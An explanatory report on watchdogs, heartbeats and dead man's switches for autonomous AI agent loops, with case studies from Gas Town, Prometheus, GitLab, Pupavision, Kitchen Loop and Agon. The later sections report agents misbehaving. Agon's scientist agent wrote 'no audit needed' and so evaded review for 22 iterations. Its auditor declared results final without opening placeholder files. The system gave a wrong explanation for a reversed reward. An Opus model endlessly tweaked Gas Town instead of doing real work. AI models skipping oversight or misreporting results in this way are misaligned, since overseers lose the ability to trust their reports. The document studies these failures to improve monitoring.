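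Bernstein calls ProgressWatch every 30 seconds, and each check uses almost no resources. ProgressWatch therefore records a stall 120 to 150 seconds after the log last changed and recommends killing the agent after 300 to 330 seconds. After about five minutes of silence from the Deacon, Boot would only just have begun to send it reminders about its mail.

ProgressWatch is fast because it checks only whether a log has stopped growing, not why. If an agent runs a ten-minute test suite that writes nothing to its log, ProgressWatch recommends killing it halfway through. An agent that repeats the same useless step keeps its log growing and passes every check. So ProgressWatch does not refute Gas Town's claim that ordinary code cannot distinguish a stuck agent from a thinking one. Its rule is fast and predictable, but it will sometimes recommend killing a working agent. Whether that trade-off is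 acceptable depends on how much work a kill destroys and whether another part of the system restarts the task, since ProgressWatch does not.

The method also requires a log in a known place. In the published table, only the connection to Claude supports the method, and support for Codex, Cursor, Gemini and two other tools is planned. For now, Bernstein detects only when the processes of those five tools exit, so it misses hangs.

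ProgressWatch has no thread of its own. Bernstein's dispatch loop calls it on each tick, so if that loop hangs, ProgressWatch stops taking samples, recording stalls and recommending kills. It can monitor the agents but not the dispatcher. Gas Town's Daemon is less exposed to this problem because it is a separate program from the agents it checks.

### Sessions without agents, and a Deacon without a patrol

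Gas Town's documentation lists several ways in which its watchers have failed. One is the "zombie" session, in which tmux keeps the terminal open after the agent inside it has died. The Daemon checked whether a session existed but not whether an agent was running in it, so it did not replace the dead agent. Its wake messages would have gone to a terminal with no agent to read them. The documentation advises the operator to kill such a session by hand, and lists the Daemon's inability to do so as a bug.

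The Witness looks for zombies among the workers by comparing several records. According to Gas Town's *Polecat Lifecycle and Patrol Coordination*, it searches for sessions that are still open after the worker began to sign off, dead sessions that still have work attached, and sessions that are still running after their task was closed. These comparisons can also make up for lost messages. If the message announcing a finished task never arrives, the next patrol finds the mismatch in the records. However, the Witness can't make any of these repairs if it has stopped.

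In another case from 2026, the Deacon never ran its own patrol. The command that should have assigned it the patrol at startup failed, and the Deacon sent the patrol to one of the projects instead. The system started a worker there, which went through the whole patrol but could not file the final report because workers lack permission. The worker reported a bug and ended its session. The next cycle started a new worker, with the same result.

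The system looked busy to anyone watching activity, because agents started, worked, used tokens and signed off. The heartbeat file might not have revealed the fault either. If the patrol includes the command that refreshes the file, each worker may have kept the Deacon's heartbeat fresh. A heartbeat should therefore identify the process that sent it. The final report would have been better evidence, since only the Deacon could file it. A watchdog that checked for one report per patrol would have raised an alarm after the first cycle.

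### Three heartbeats that disagreed

Those failures could hide a stop. Gas Town has also had the opposite problem, with watchers reporting healthy agents as stuck. One reason was that it keeps heartbeats in three places, which Gas Town describes as follows:

| Where the heartbeat is | What refreshes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The Deacon's heartbeat file | The Deacon's heartbeat commands | The Daemon and a plugin that looks for stuck agents |
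| A record for each session | A general heartbeat command, with a state such as "working" or "idle" | The Witness |
| A label on the Deacon's entry in the work database | The step in which the Deacon waits for its next signal | The Witnesses, when they check on the Deacon |

In one incident, the Deacon refreshed its session record but not its file. When the file passed its age limit, the plugin reported the Deacon as stuck, although it was still working. Both stores accurately held what had been written to them, but the plugin wrongly treated the file's age as the time since the Deacon's last sign of activity.

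The label could be wrong for much longer, because the Deacon refreshed it only when it reached the step where it waits for a signal. A healthy Deacon's label could stay stale for hours if its sessions kept handing over to their successors before that step, hit a usage limit or spent a very long time on one patrol. The Witnesses allow the label to be at most five minutes old, so they could raise a false alarm for nearly all of that time.

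The session record has a different weakness, because the Witness relies on the state that a worker reports about itself instead of inferring it from a timer. A worker can report that it is "stuck", which is useful if it knows it is blocked. But a worker that hangs cannot update its record, as the developers argued about the Deacon, and its last entry may still read "working". The Witness therefore needs to check the age of the entry as well as its content.

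A watcher can also raise a false alarm when it cannot find a worker's record. In April 2026, the contributor 8888 (2026) fixed a fault in which two parts of Gas Town calculated different identifiers for the same worker, so the system failed to record each worker's state when it started. The workers ran normally, but the list of agents showed them as "stalled" and the Witness raised false alarms.

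### Cross-checking, and watching the watcher

After the incident with the heartbeat file, the developers changed how heartbeats are written and read. The Deacon's commands now refresh its file and, if its label is getting old, refresh the label at the same time. Gas Town also introduced a rule that monitoring scripts must never declare an agent stuck based on a single store. A script must first check when the agent's tmux window last showed activity. If the session is live and only the store is stale, the script should treat the problem as a fault in recording the heartbeat.

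Requiring two signs of a hang reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy agent's heartbeat file is stale in one check out of 100, that its window is inactive in one check out of 50, and that the two are independent. Both signs would then wrongly suggest a hang in one check out of 5,000. Suppose also that 5 percent of real hangs leave the file fresh, for instance because another process refreshes it, and that 10 percent, independently, leave the window active. The combined rule then misses 14.5 percent of real hangs (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), compared with 5 percent for the file alone. A window could stay active during a hang if the agent's terminal keeps drawing a moving progress indicator while the agent waits for a reply that never comes.

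To address these false alarms, the developers added a second timestamp, which the plugin compares with the first, so no AI agent has to interpret the screen. The rule is also relevant to the argument about mechanical watchdogs because, at least for this kind of error, the watchers needed better data more than they needed better judgement.

The label exists so that the Witnesses can watch the Deacon. Each Witness checks it and alerts the Mayor if the Deacon seems unresponsive, and the Deacon checks on the Witnesses during its patrol. Mutual watching is one way to end a chain of monitors. With it, the Witnesses can detect a hung Deacon even if the Daemon has also hung and no longer starts Boot. The documentation says that the Daemon restarts automatically, which handles a crash but not necessarily a hang.

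Each project has a Witness that watches the Deacon, so if one Witness fails, the others still watch the Deacon. But they all read the same label. When that label was stale by mistake, every Witness had the same wrong evidence, and alarms from five of them would have been no more convincing than an alarm from one. The Witnesses send their alerts to the Mayor, another AI agent, so a person learns of the problem only if the Mayor is working and passes it on.

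### Why Yegge stopped using it

In August 2026, Yegge explained why he had given up on Gas Town (quoted in Willison, 2026). He had used the system only to build itself, and it worked "brilliantly" with Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 had what he calls the "just two more things" tic, meaning it always found something else to adjust in Gas Town and never got to real work. The habit persisted, and the system "effectively burned down". Yegge adds that Gas Town "had other problems, too, but 4.7 was the final straw".

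In describing the tic, Yegge is complaining about the model. Agents that keep adjusting Gas Town still start patrols and refresh heartbeats, and they can answer "ALIVE" within a minute, so a chain of watchdogs that checks for hangs has no reason to raise an alarm. But the agents were not making progress towards anything Yegge wanted from the system, and a better watchdog for hung agents would not have helped with that.

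He says nothing specific about the watchers, though they may have been among the "other problems" that he leaves unnamed in the passage. In a May interview with The New Stack, listed in Yegge's *Steve's Press*, he had said that the rest of the architecture "has been stable", although he had expected it to become simpler as models improved. *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026) reports that by then he had moved all his own work to a successor, Gas City. His note about that move does not mention Opus 4.7 or any fault in the watchers.

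## Alarms that fire on silence: Prometheus and a laboratory camera

Like Gas Town's watchers, the monitoring software behind large websites can fail without anyone noticing, because it sends no alerts when it has crashed, just as it sends none when nothing is wrong. The usual remedy is a dead man's switch, an alarm that fires when a regular message fails to arrive. The name comes from a handle in a train driver's cab that stops the train if the driver lets go.

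### How a constant alert tests the delivery path

Prometheus is a widely used open-source monitoring program. At regular intervals, it fetches and stores measurements from the servers it monitors. It also repeatedly runs a list of queries, called rules, over the stored measurements. If a query returns any result, Prometheus raises an alert. A companion program, Alertmanager, merges duplicate alerts and forwards them to a chat channel, an email address or a paging service such as PagerDuty, which calls the engineer on duty.

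An alert rule for an autonomous loop might return a result when the last finished round is more than 30 minutes old. If a later update renames the measurement it uses, the query finds nothing and the alert can never fire. Cloudflare's *Monitoring our monitoring* (2022) explains that Prometheus gives no error then, because a query for data that do not exist is still valid. One extra letter in a name has the same effect, as does a time window that is too short. Prometheus needs two measurements to calculate a rate, so if it collects one a minute, a one-minute window never produces a result. Cloudflare's engineers ran into the renaming problem several times, for instance after upgrading the program that reports on their servers' operating systems.

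A dead man's switch raises an alarm when an expected signal stops arriving. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes the usual method, which starts with an alert rule that is always true. The query `vector(1)` returns 1 whatever the state of the servers, so the alert fires all the time. Alertmanager sends this alert every few minutes to a service outside the organization, which notifies an engineer if it receives nothing for that interval plus some slack. Each message that arrives shows that the path from the rule to the receiver was working a moment ago. Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends testing the whole path this way rather than setting a separate alert for each part.

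The method works only if a receiver expects the message. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* describes a database product that includes the constant alert, but the product's Alertmanager discards the notifications to avoid noise. Unless the operator connects the alert to a receiver, it can stop without triggering an alarm.

### What the constant alert catches and misses

The path has six links, and the constant alert tests some of them much better than others:

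| Link | Breakage it catches | Breakage it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | A complete stop, but only if the rule reads collected data | Missing or renamed data from one server |
| Rule | Prometheus has crashed or no longer runs its rules | Someone has deleted or mistyped the important rules |
| Alertmanager | A crash, or wrong credentials for the receiver | A fault that affects only messages to people |
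| Network | The whole site has lost its connection | Only the route to the paging service has failed |
| Receiver | None | The receiver has stopped checking for messages |
| Person | None | Nobody reads the alarm or acts on it |

The rule `vector(1)` uses no measurements, so its alert keeps firing even if Prometheus has stopped collecting them. G-Research's *Prometheus Monitoring Safety Device (PromMSD)* (2023), an open-source receiver for such alerts, recommends a rule that is true only if Prometheus has recently collected data from itself. By default, Prometheus ignores values more than five minutes old in such a query, so the alert stops about five minutes after all collection stops. The alert would keep firing if a firewall blocked only the machine running an agent loop.

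Deleted rules are harder to find, because everything along the path still works. If an engineer accidentally removes every rule about an agent loop, the constant alert still arrives on time. Cloudflare's open-source tool, pint, detects a related fault, in which a rule refers to a measurement that doesn't exist. It runs each rule's query against a live Prometheus server and, if the result is empty, checks whether every measurement named in the query exists. It can do this before an engineer's change takes effect, or continuously afterwards. Prometheus's own unit tests cannot show that a real measurement has disappeared, because they use invented data. But pint cannot detect a deleted rule, because it checks only the rules it is given. A more direct test would be to stop a spare loop on purpose and see whether the expected alert arrives.

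GitLab, which runs a software development platform, found the gap in the Alertmanager link in 2020. According to its report *Alertmanager failing to send alerts* (2020), engineers were moving Alertmanager to new servers, and the new copies could not find the template files for composing messages to Slack and PagerDuty. The old copies still sent alerts, so nobody noticed the problem until the engineers shut those copies down on the morning of July 29 and alerts stopped reaching anyone.

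GitLab already had a dead man's switch, but its heartbeats kept arriving because each was only a request to a web address and did not use the templates. GitLab concluded in its review that this "provided false comfort that alerting in general was working". The new servers had been logging errors since July 13, but Alertmanager's logs are normally almost empty, and no one had a reason to open them. Just after midnight on August 4, an engineer starting a shift noticed that a usually busy Slack channel had been empty for days. The channel's routine messages had served as an accidental heartbeat, and they were a better check than the deliberate one because they used the same templates as the real alerts.

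Alerts resumed at 01:33. By the review's timestamps, that was five days and almost 17 hours after the shutdown, although the review's stated total is a day longer. GitLab then added a second heartbeat, which continues only while Alertmanager has no errors. This heartbeat signals a fault by stopping, so the warning doesn't have to travel along the path that failed, as an ordinary alert about failed deliveries might. GitLab also began work on a heartbeat from PagerDuty to the outside receiver.

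Faults of this kind recur. GitLab's *AlertmanagerNotificationsFailing* lists three incidents from 2023, caused by another template error, a renamed Slack channel and a problem at Slack. A heartbeat sent straight to an outside receiver could have kept arriving during all three. A heartbeat is better evidence that real alerts are getting through when its route and format are closer to theirs.

Two incidents at the UK's Ministry of Justice show how much depends on the person who receives the alert. In both, a hosted service probed the ministry's Prometheus server from outside instead of waiting for its heartbeats. The Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2022-11-15* (2022) records a failed probe at 16:03 on a Tuesday. Staff declared an incident two minutes later and had the server running again after 27 minutes. No user had reported the outage.

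In the earlier case, the outside check detected the problem at 22:05 on a Saturday. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2021-09-04* (2021), the probe failed because Prometheus kept running out of memory and restarting. Staff repaired it at 12:16 the next day, more than 14 hours later, and the cluster lost all its application measurements from the time between. The record gives the repair time as 5 hours and 16 minutes, which would fit a clock started at 7:00 on Sunday morning, perhaps when somebody first looked.

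### Grafana Labs and Airbnb

A Prometheus server that monitors itself has the same weakness as OpenClaw's built-in alerts. PromLabs' *Meta-Monitoring Architecture* therefore recommends a separate pair of servers that only monitor the others. Grafana Labs and Airbnb use similar setups, with a dead man's switch at the end of the chain.

Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes a network of clusters (groups of machines that run programs together), each with its own pair of Prometheus servers. Other servers in different regions monitor all these pairs and one another. If a whole cluster goes down, a monitoring server in another region raises the alert.

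Having servers monitor each other works less well when they all fail at once. Grafana Labs notes that such global outages are rare but often follow a configuration change, because its engineers give every server the same settings. A mistake in those settings can disable all the servers, and the monitoring with them.

An alert that is always firing covers this case. Alertmanager sends it to PagerDuty every 15 minutes, and PagerDuty forwards it to Dead Man's Snitch, a hosted service that raises an alarm if it doesn't receive at least one message an hour. PagerDuty closes each alert after ten minutes so that the next one counts as new. If Dead Man's Snitch measures the hour from the last message and checks continuously, its alarm comes 45 to 60 minutes after the path breaks, and losing a few messages doesn't cause a false alarm.

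Grafana's Alertmanagers merge identical alerts from all their servers. One surviving Prometheus server may therefore keep the heartbeat going, so the heartbeat proves only that at least one route still works. The mutual monitoring has to detect partial failures. PromMSD can keep a separate countdown for each server, which makes partial failures visible at the receiver but requires each server's alert to carry a distinct label.

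Allawala's *Monitoring reliably at scale* describes how Airbnb's engineers discovered that their monitoring ran on the same systems it was supposed to monitor. A failure in the shared network layer, for example, would also have blocked the measurements needed to detect it. Airbnb moved its monitoring to dedicated clusters and built a separate network route for it. A second set of Prometheus servers now monitors the first from isolated machines in other data centre zones. Airbnb also runs each of these servers on a different machine from the Alertmanager it reports to, so one broken machine cannot disable both.

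Nothing yet monitored this second set, and Allawala writes that another layer "would just lead to an infinite regress". Airbnb instead has a rule that fires as long as Prometheus is collecting data correctly. Alertmanager continuously sends the alert to a message service at Amazon, where a CloudWatch alarm counts the messages that arrive. If they stop, the alarm pages the engineer on duty. The receiver only counts messages and needs no copy of Airbnb's measurements or rules, so far less in it can break.

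Of the two designs, only Grafana's detects an outage at PagerDuty, the paging service. Its heartbeats pass through PagerDuty, so an outage there stops them and sets off the alarm at Dead Man's Snitch. This helps only if the alarm reaches an engineer by another route, such as email. Airbnb's heartbeats go directly to Amazon, and PagerDuty is used only after the alarm fires. If PagerDuty fails, Amazon still receives heartbeats and the alarm doesn't fire, even though pages can't reach anyone.

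Airbnb's choice also makes the last step depend on Amazon, which had a large outage on October 20, 2025. IsDown's *Outage in incident.io* (2025) reproduces notices from incident.io, which pages engineers for its customers. The outage affected several of incident.io's suppliers, and its pages went out with severe delays. An organization whose servers, heartbeat receiver and paging service all depend on one cloud provider could lose all three at once.

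### Jobs that never start

Scheduled jobs also need alarms that fire on silence. GitLab's *Periodic Job Monitoring* describes Prometheus alerts for jobs that are running for too long or took too long to finish. Both conditions require a job to have started, so the alerts miss jobs that never start, as OpenClaw's failure counter did.

GitLab therefore gives such a job its own web address at Dead Man's Snitch and an expected interval between runs. The job contacts the address on every run, and the service raises an alarm if a contact is overdue. The job should make contact at the end, after checking its result, because a contact at the start shows only that the scheduler worked. GitLab's engineers set up these addresses by hand, so a job that nobody has registered has no alarm.

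The Prometheus documentation suggests a deadline long enough for at least two full runs. Its example is a job that runs every four hours and takes one hour, with an alarm if ten hours pass without a success. Suppose such a job starts at midnight and succeeds at 01:00. If the 04:00 run fails and the 08:00 run succeeds, the gap between successes is eight hours and no alarm fires. If the scheduler stops after the first run, the alarm fires at 11:00, seven hours after the first missed start. The documentation advises teams that cannot tolerate one failed run to schedule the job more often.

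Prometheus could also apply this deadline, with a rule that checks the age of the last success. But a new job that has never run has no last success, so the rule would return nothing and would need a second condition that is true when the measurement is missing. The outside service doesn't need this condition as long as its countdown begins when an engineer registers the job.

### When the outside service stops

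An outside receiver is also a program and can stop silently. Dead Man's Snitch's *Delayed Missing Alerts* (2024), a notice from April 16, describes an earlier day when an update shut down the process that looks for overdue heartbeats and did not restart it. The process was down from 12:49 to 20:22 UTC. The company learned of the problem from a customer whose alarm should have gone off. It had an alert for this failure, but the alert depended on the stopped process. *Delayed notifications*, a notice from the similar service Healthchecks.io, describes almost seven hours without alerts one February, after an invalid schedule entry made the notification jobs crash and restart repeatedly.

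Hosted schedulers have the same weakness. *Scheduled trigger stops firing silently, survives every documented remediation* (2026) is a developer's report about an app on Forge, a platform on which Atlassian runs extensions to products such as Jira. Every five minutes, a scheduled trigger was supposed to start a function that retried unfinished work. The function last ran at 22:42 UTC on August 8, 2026, and the logs showed no error after that. The rest of the app still worked, including its storage and its responses to web requests.

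The next morning, the developer deployed a new version, ran the upgrade command, removed and reinstalled the app, and renamed the trigger. According to Atlassian's documentation, changing a trigger's definition recreates all triggers, but none of these steps helped. A fresh installation in a second environment ran three times at the correct interval and then stopped too. After about 36 hours, or some 430 missed runs, the trigger started again, and the developer could not tell why.

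The cause is still unknown. The three correct runs make a simple configuration error unlikely, as the developer argues, but they do not rule out a fault in the app's code. Another user replied that a similar case had involved code that did not properly wait for its background operations to finish. Atlassian's scheduler has failed at other times. Atlassian (2026) reported on February 6 that scheduled triggers had not been running as expected since about 02:00 UTC, and that its engineers had reversed an update to fix this. On August 25, Atlassian announced that five-minute triggers had not fired for some apps for almost three hours. Neither notice covers the dates in the developer's report.

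The developer has since changed the app so that incoming requests also cause it to retry unfinished work. The scheduled trigger is now a backup, and an operator can start the work by hand. The app also stores the time of its last scheduled run, so a later check can detect that the next one is overdue. But if that check runs only when a request arrives, another stop could go unnoticed over a weekend with few requests. If the app had sent a message to an outside receiver after each run, the missing messages would have revealed the first stop within minutes. The receiver would also have kept a record of the gap after the trigger recovered. This matters because, as the developer points out, nobody looks for the data lost during a stop that ends by itself.

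The outside receiver can be less reliable than the system it watches, as long as the two fail for different reasons and so are rarely down together. Stapelberg's *Prometheus Alertmanager meta-monitoring* (2015) describes such a receiver, built from a Gmail account and a short script on Google's servers. Prometheus sends a test email once a day, and each morning the script looks for one from the past two days. If it finds none, it emails Stapelberg. The script shares neither code nor hardware with Prometheus, so one bug or one broken machine is unlikely to stop both. However, a stop can go unnoticed for one to three days.

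With this arrangement, a customer loses time only if both the loop and the receiver fail. When Dead Man's Snitch went seven and a half hours without checking heartbeats, most customers were unharmed because their systems were running normally. A customer whose loop stopped at 13:00 that day and stayed down would have received the alarm after 20:22, when the company restarted the checking process and it went through the overdue heartbeats.

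The monitored system can also watch its receiver. PromMSD's instructions include a Prometheus rule that raises an alert if PromMSD has been missing for five minutes. This matters because PromMSD keeps its countdowns only in memory and starts one when it receives a server's first heartbeat. If PromMSD restarts while a Prometheus server is down, it has no record of that server and never raises the alarm. The instructions also describe a test in which an operator deliberately silences the heartbeat and waits for the alarm. The same test works with a hosted service, and it is the only one of these checks that also tests whether the person responsible responds.

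### Pupavision: 51 hours without a picture

*Big Brains, Tiny Board* (Sadler, Graham and Worley, 2026) describes a small instrument that has both an AI agent and a dead man's switch. Biologists who study growth in fruit flies need to know when larvae turn into pupae, and often return to the incubator every few hours, including at night, to count them. The instrument, Pupavision, replaces these visits with a camera and a single-board computer, and takes a picture every ten minutes. Its parts cost about $45 to $75. The agent, Claude Code, runs on the board, while its model runs in the cloud. The agent wrote much of the instrument's software and can change its settings and repair faults.

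In an early version, the capture loop got its pictures from the camera's live-view program. That program was stopped during work on the instrument's dashboard (Sadler and colleagues do not say whether the agent did it). The capture loop stopped receiving pictures, and nothing restarted it. The experiment lost 51 hours, or about 306 pictures, before anyone noticed. The dashboard work had no obvious connection with the recording, so whoever did it had little reason to check the camera afterwards.

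Sadler and colleagues responded by moving capture into a separate service that reads the camera directly and needs neither the agent nor the internet. The operating system supervises this service and restarts it after a crash. They also added a stall check, presumably to catch hangs, which this kind of supervisor misses. They do not describe how the check works, but the age of the newest picture would reveal both crashes and hangs.

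The last addition was an external heartbeat. The instrument regularly checks in with a separate service, which sends a message to the researcher's phone when the check-ins stop. This detects a power cut or a lost network connection, either of which would silence any alarm running on the board. In the published design, the capture loop sends the check-ins, so they are also evidence that the loop is running.

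The agent also has a daily wake-up turn, in which it checks the age of the newest picture, the free disk space, the network and any failed services, and repairs what it can. Such a turn would probably have cut the 51-hour loss to about a day if the agent was logged in. Sadler and colleagues decided not to rely on it. Their rule is that the agent must run alongside a safeguard that does not depend on the language model.

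A later run tested part of this design. It began on June 5, 2026, lasted 26 days and stored about 3,580 pictures. The agent was logged out for eleven of those days, but capture continued. One picture every ten minutes would have made 3,744, so the total is about 4 percent short. A single gap of some 27 hours would explain the difference, but so would an average interval of 10 minutes and 27 seconds, for instance if the program waits ten minutes after finishing each picture. The times of the individual pictures could distinguish the two explanations.

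The run shows that capture no longer depends on the agent. It is weaker evidence about the alarm, because Sadler and colleagues report no stop in which the outside heartbeat had to alert anyone. The only part known to have stopped was the agent, which could not run its daily checks while logged out. The outside heartbeat could not reveal this because it came from the capture loop, which was healthy. That is acceptable for Pupavision, where the pictures matter more than the agent's maintenance. In an autonomous loop where the agent does the main work, the same arrangement would report a healthy system for eleven days, so the agent would need its own heartbeat, sent each time it finished a round.

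## Kitchen Loop and Agon: self-improving projects with parts that had silently failed

A heartbeat after every finished round shows that a loop is running, but some of its parts may have contributed nothing. Two papers from 2026 describe loops that kept finishing rounds while some of their agents produced no output or their evaluations could not be trusted. The developers wrote both accounts themselves, and neither paper includes an independent check of the incidents.

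### How Kitchen Loop tests a product

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a framework in which an AI agent uses a software product as a customer would, reports what breaks and repairs it. A full iteration has six phases. Backlog selects the work, Ideate tries out a use of the product, and Triage turns the problems into tickets. Execute writes the fixes, Polish reviews and merges them, and Regress tests whether the product is at least as good as before. Roy ran the loop for more than 285 iterations on two products from Almanak, a company that builds software for trading on blockchains.

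One of these products, Edge, has more than 46 detection agents that scan market data and produce signals, such as a claim that a lending rate has become unusually attractive. Regress can't replay a signal later because the market will have changed, so it relies on four quality gates. The first checks the signal's format, and the second compares its claims with live data from outside services. The third checks for stale or duplicate signals, and the fourth uses three AI models to judge whether the conclusion follows from the data.

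### Three faults in the early iterations

One of Edge's agents was listed in the configuration but missing from the system that runs the agents, so it never produced a signal. This was hard to notice because some healthy agents produced no signal either. One needed data from earlier runs before it could report anything, and another watched for votes when no vote was taking place. The loop therefore waits for a second run without a signal before it excludes a suspect agent. Comparing the agents in the configuration with those in the running system would have revealed the missing one immediately.

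A second fault kept more than 33 agents, about 75 percent of the total, out of quality testing. Edge has a cooldown, a waiting period between an agent's runs, and its rule against duplicates prevented the loop from reaching these agents. Roy's figures imply about 44 agents in all, so the quality results at that time covered only about eleven. The loop later needed a way to bypass the cooldown, and Roy still lists how to distinguish a waiting agent from a broken one as an open problem.

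The third fault was in the gate that checks facts. When outside services could neither confirm nor refute a claim, the gate counted the signal as failed instead of recording it as "unverifiable", which treated gaps in the loop's evidence as errors by its agents. In the first ten iterations, 9 to 31 percent of signals were unverifiable. The lowest pass rate that Roy gives for this gate is 69 percent. If that figure comes from the iteration with 31 percent unverifiable, which Roy does not say, every failure in that iteration was a claim the gate could not check rather than one it found false. The unverifiable share later fell to zero as the loop added checks for every type of signal.

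Roy says the loop found and fixed this third fault through its own triage process. He does not name the phase that detected the other two. Ideate is a plausible candidate, since it runs the agents and detects which ones respond.

A longer failure affected the other product, a framework for automated trading strategies. For about twenty iterations between 53 and 74, the regression tests ran "blind" because the working copies of the code lacked a key for a data service. The loop eventually detected the pattern and added a check for the key before each run. Roy doesn't say what the tests recorded in the meantime. He presents iterations 55 to 70, which fall in the same period, as sixteen in a row without a new bug. Those counts come from Ideate, so the blind tests may not be why no new bugs were found, but they couldn't have shown that the counts were wrong.

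This also weakens the paper's main claim of zero regressions, which Roy defines as no regressions detected by the loop's own tests. He reports elsewhere that agents sometimes undid earlier work while merging code, and that a person had to notice and reverse the damage.

### Agon: 22 iterations without an auditor

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research topic through experiments to a draft paper. In the experiment stage, a scientist agent plans the runs and interprets the results, and coder agents carry out the runs on remote servers. An auditor agent checks the plan, the code and the results. One project tested a "router" that chooses which of several existing robot-control models handles a task.

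The router project ran its first 22 iterations without an auditor. The scientist agent had written "no audit needed" in the project's state file. By the time the developers added an auditor, the project had spent $579 across four servers and launched 69 evaluation cells, each presumably one model tested on one task. Nineteen cells had valid success rates above zero, and another nineteen had success rates of zero that nobody had diagnosed. The paper does not account for the remaining 31.

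The auditor began its first report by criticizing the scientist's decision to go without an audit. According to the paper, all 105 audit reports in the project contained a finding that required a response. The paper does not say whether the nineteen zeros came from bad methods or broken evaluation.

A failed model and a failed harness (the software that runs the test) "look identical in the result summary", in the paper's words. Mistaking a harness fault for a bad model can end a good line of research, and the opposite mistake can waste weeks on a search for a bug that does not exist.

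Either explanation is plausible. Some of the robot models kept the numbers for scaling their inputs and movements in a separate file, and different versions of a software library looked for it in different places. A model that loaded the wrong numbers might run without an error and fail every task. However, an earlier Agon project had also recorded zeros that the developers considered genuine. Its model's training error fell from 0.37 to 0.09, but the robot never completed a task held back from training.

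The auditor did not reliably notice missing scores. On June 2, two days after it started, it concluded that the project had found its best design and needed no more experiments. More than thirty metrics files for that design contained only placeholders. The auditor had checked that the files existed but had not opened them. The project began drafting a paper, and the developers discovered the problem the next morning. When they later gave a single model the same files without hinting at a problem, it opened them and immediately noticed that the results were missing.

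Most of these details come from an appendix that Agon itself generated, according to the paper. The spending and the cell counts are therefore Agon's own account of its history, and its agents had already misreported results in this project. The main text separately mentions a paper drafted around invalid metrics files, but not the nineteen zeros.

### Zero, missing and never scored

The faults in Edge's gate and Agon's evaluations would have been easier to see if the loops had stored a failed result differently from a failed evaluation. A single number cannot do this, so each result needs a status next to its score:

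| What happened | Score | Status | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer ran and the result failed | 0 | Scored | Discard the change |
| The scorer ran but could not decide | Empty | Unverifiable, with a reason | Look for other evidence |
| The scorer crashed | Empty | Error, with a reason | Repeat the evaluation |
| The scorer never ran | Empty | Waiting, with a start time | Raise an alarm after a deadline |

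The loop has to create the "waiting" entry before it calls the scorer, so that a watchdog can check the age of the oldest waiting entry.

The difference matters most when a loop uses scores to decide what to keep, as GitHub Next's research prototype Autoloop does. Suppose such a loop's best version succeeded in seven of ten runs. In ten runs of a new version, six succeed, one fails, and the scorer crashes on the other three.

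| Treatment of the three crashes | New version's average | Decision against the old 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as zeros | 6/10 = 60% | Discard |
| Left out | 6/7 ≈ 86% | Keep |
| Treated as unknown | Between 60% and 90% | Score the three runs again |

The first two treatments lead to opposite decisions from the same runs. The third shows that the evidence does not yet support either. If at least two of the three unscored runs turn out to be successes, the new version has the better average. (Ten runs are too few to be confident in a difference of one success, but many loops would act on it.)

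If the scorer keeps crashing in three of every ten runs, counting crashes as zeros can stop the loop's progress. The old version's 70 percent was measured before the crashes began. A new version can now score at most seven out of ten, even if it never fails, so it can tie with the old version but never beat it.

Leaving crashes out of the average can also mislead, because the new version may have caused them, for instance by using up all the memory. A version that succeeds once and crashes the scorer nine times would then get a perfect average. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer infrastructure, avoids this by counting an attempt as zero if the agent damages its environment so badly that the scorer cannot run. The report marks such attempts as "uncovered". Failures that occur before the agent starts work are retried.

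*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) scores a run as zero if its isolated test environment crashes or a request to an outside service times out. This is fair to the methods being compared only if they suffer such faults equally often. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), in its analysis of why agents fail, instead filters out infrastructure failures, which made up roughly 27 percent of the original trials. It keeps runs in which the agent ran out of time, and 11.8 percent of those that were scored had solved the task. A loop that automatically scored agent timeouts as zero would count these successes as failures.

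*SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses a rule better suited to an autonomous loop. If scoring fails because of the infrastructure, the researchers rescore the saved final state where possible and otherwise repeat the run. They never record a scorer's error as a failed task. A loop can do the same if it saves each result before scoring it. Rescoring often takes far fewer resources than repeating the agent's work.

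Any average should also come with the number of runs behind it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines coverage as the number of scored runs divided by the number of planned runs, which is 70 percent in the example above. Epoch AI reports that infrastructure problems limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in a coding benchmark when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 could change a score over the full set by at most 4.6 percentage points, which matters when two models have close scores.

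A watchdog could raise an alarm when coverage falls, but it must get the number of planned runs from somewhere other than the results. During Edge's cooldown fault, a watchdog that counted only the agents that reached the gates would have reported about eleven out of eleven. It could have detected that three quarters were missing only by checking against the full list of agents.

### Known-answer tests

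A known-answer test runs the scorer on a case whose correct score is known. For a loop that makes a program faster, one case could be a change that reliably cuts running time by 20 percent, and another could be the unchanged program, which should show no gain. If the scorer returns an error or a clearly wrong score, the loop should stop accepting or rejecting changes until someone repairs the scorer.

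Such a test could have caught a fault that Sun and colleagues describe in their main text. The reward in a search program was reversed, so the program explored the worst option at every step. When asked about the poor results, the system gave a plausible but wrong explanation and did not inspect the reward values. Comparing the scores of one good position and one bad position would have revealed the reversal.

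The nineteen zeros could have been tested in a similar way. The earlier Agon project had measured success rates of 92 to 96 percent for specialized models on familiar tasks. If one of those models had scored zero on one of those tasks in the new harness, the harness would have been the likely cause. A normal score would have ruled out faults only in the parts of the harness that the models share. Another model could still have been loading the wrong scaling numbers, so a model that uses different parts of the harness needs its own test. GitLab's first dead man's switch had the same limitation, because its heartbeat did not use the broken message templates.

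Kitchen Loop uses known-answer tests that Roy calls canaries. For Edge, these are 21 deliberately bad signals in four grades of difficulty and three simulated data-service faults. An obvious canary contains an impossible value, such as a yield of 999,999 percent, and a harder one reports a real event that is already over. The gates caught every obvious canary in all 163 iterations on Edge, but for more than 70 iterations they caught only a third of the second grade, which is mainly outdated information. The three AI models that serve as the last gate caught between none and two per iteration, with no lasting improvement. Fixed rules, including lists of outdated stories, raised the rate to 100 percent.

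That result is less impressive if the rules were written to fit the canaries. A list of outdated stories can catch the five test signals and still miss the next story to go out of date. Roy does not report a test with canaries that the loop had not seen while improving the rules.

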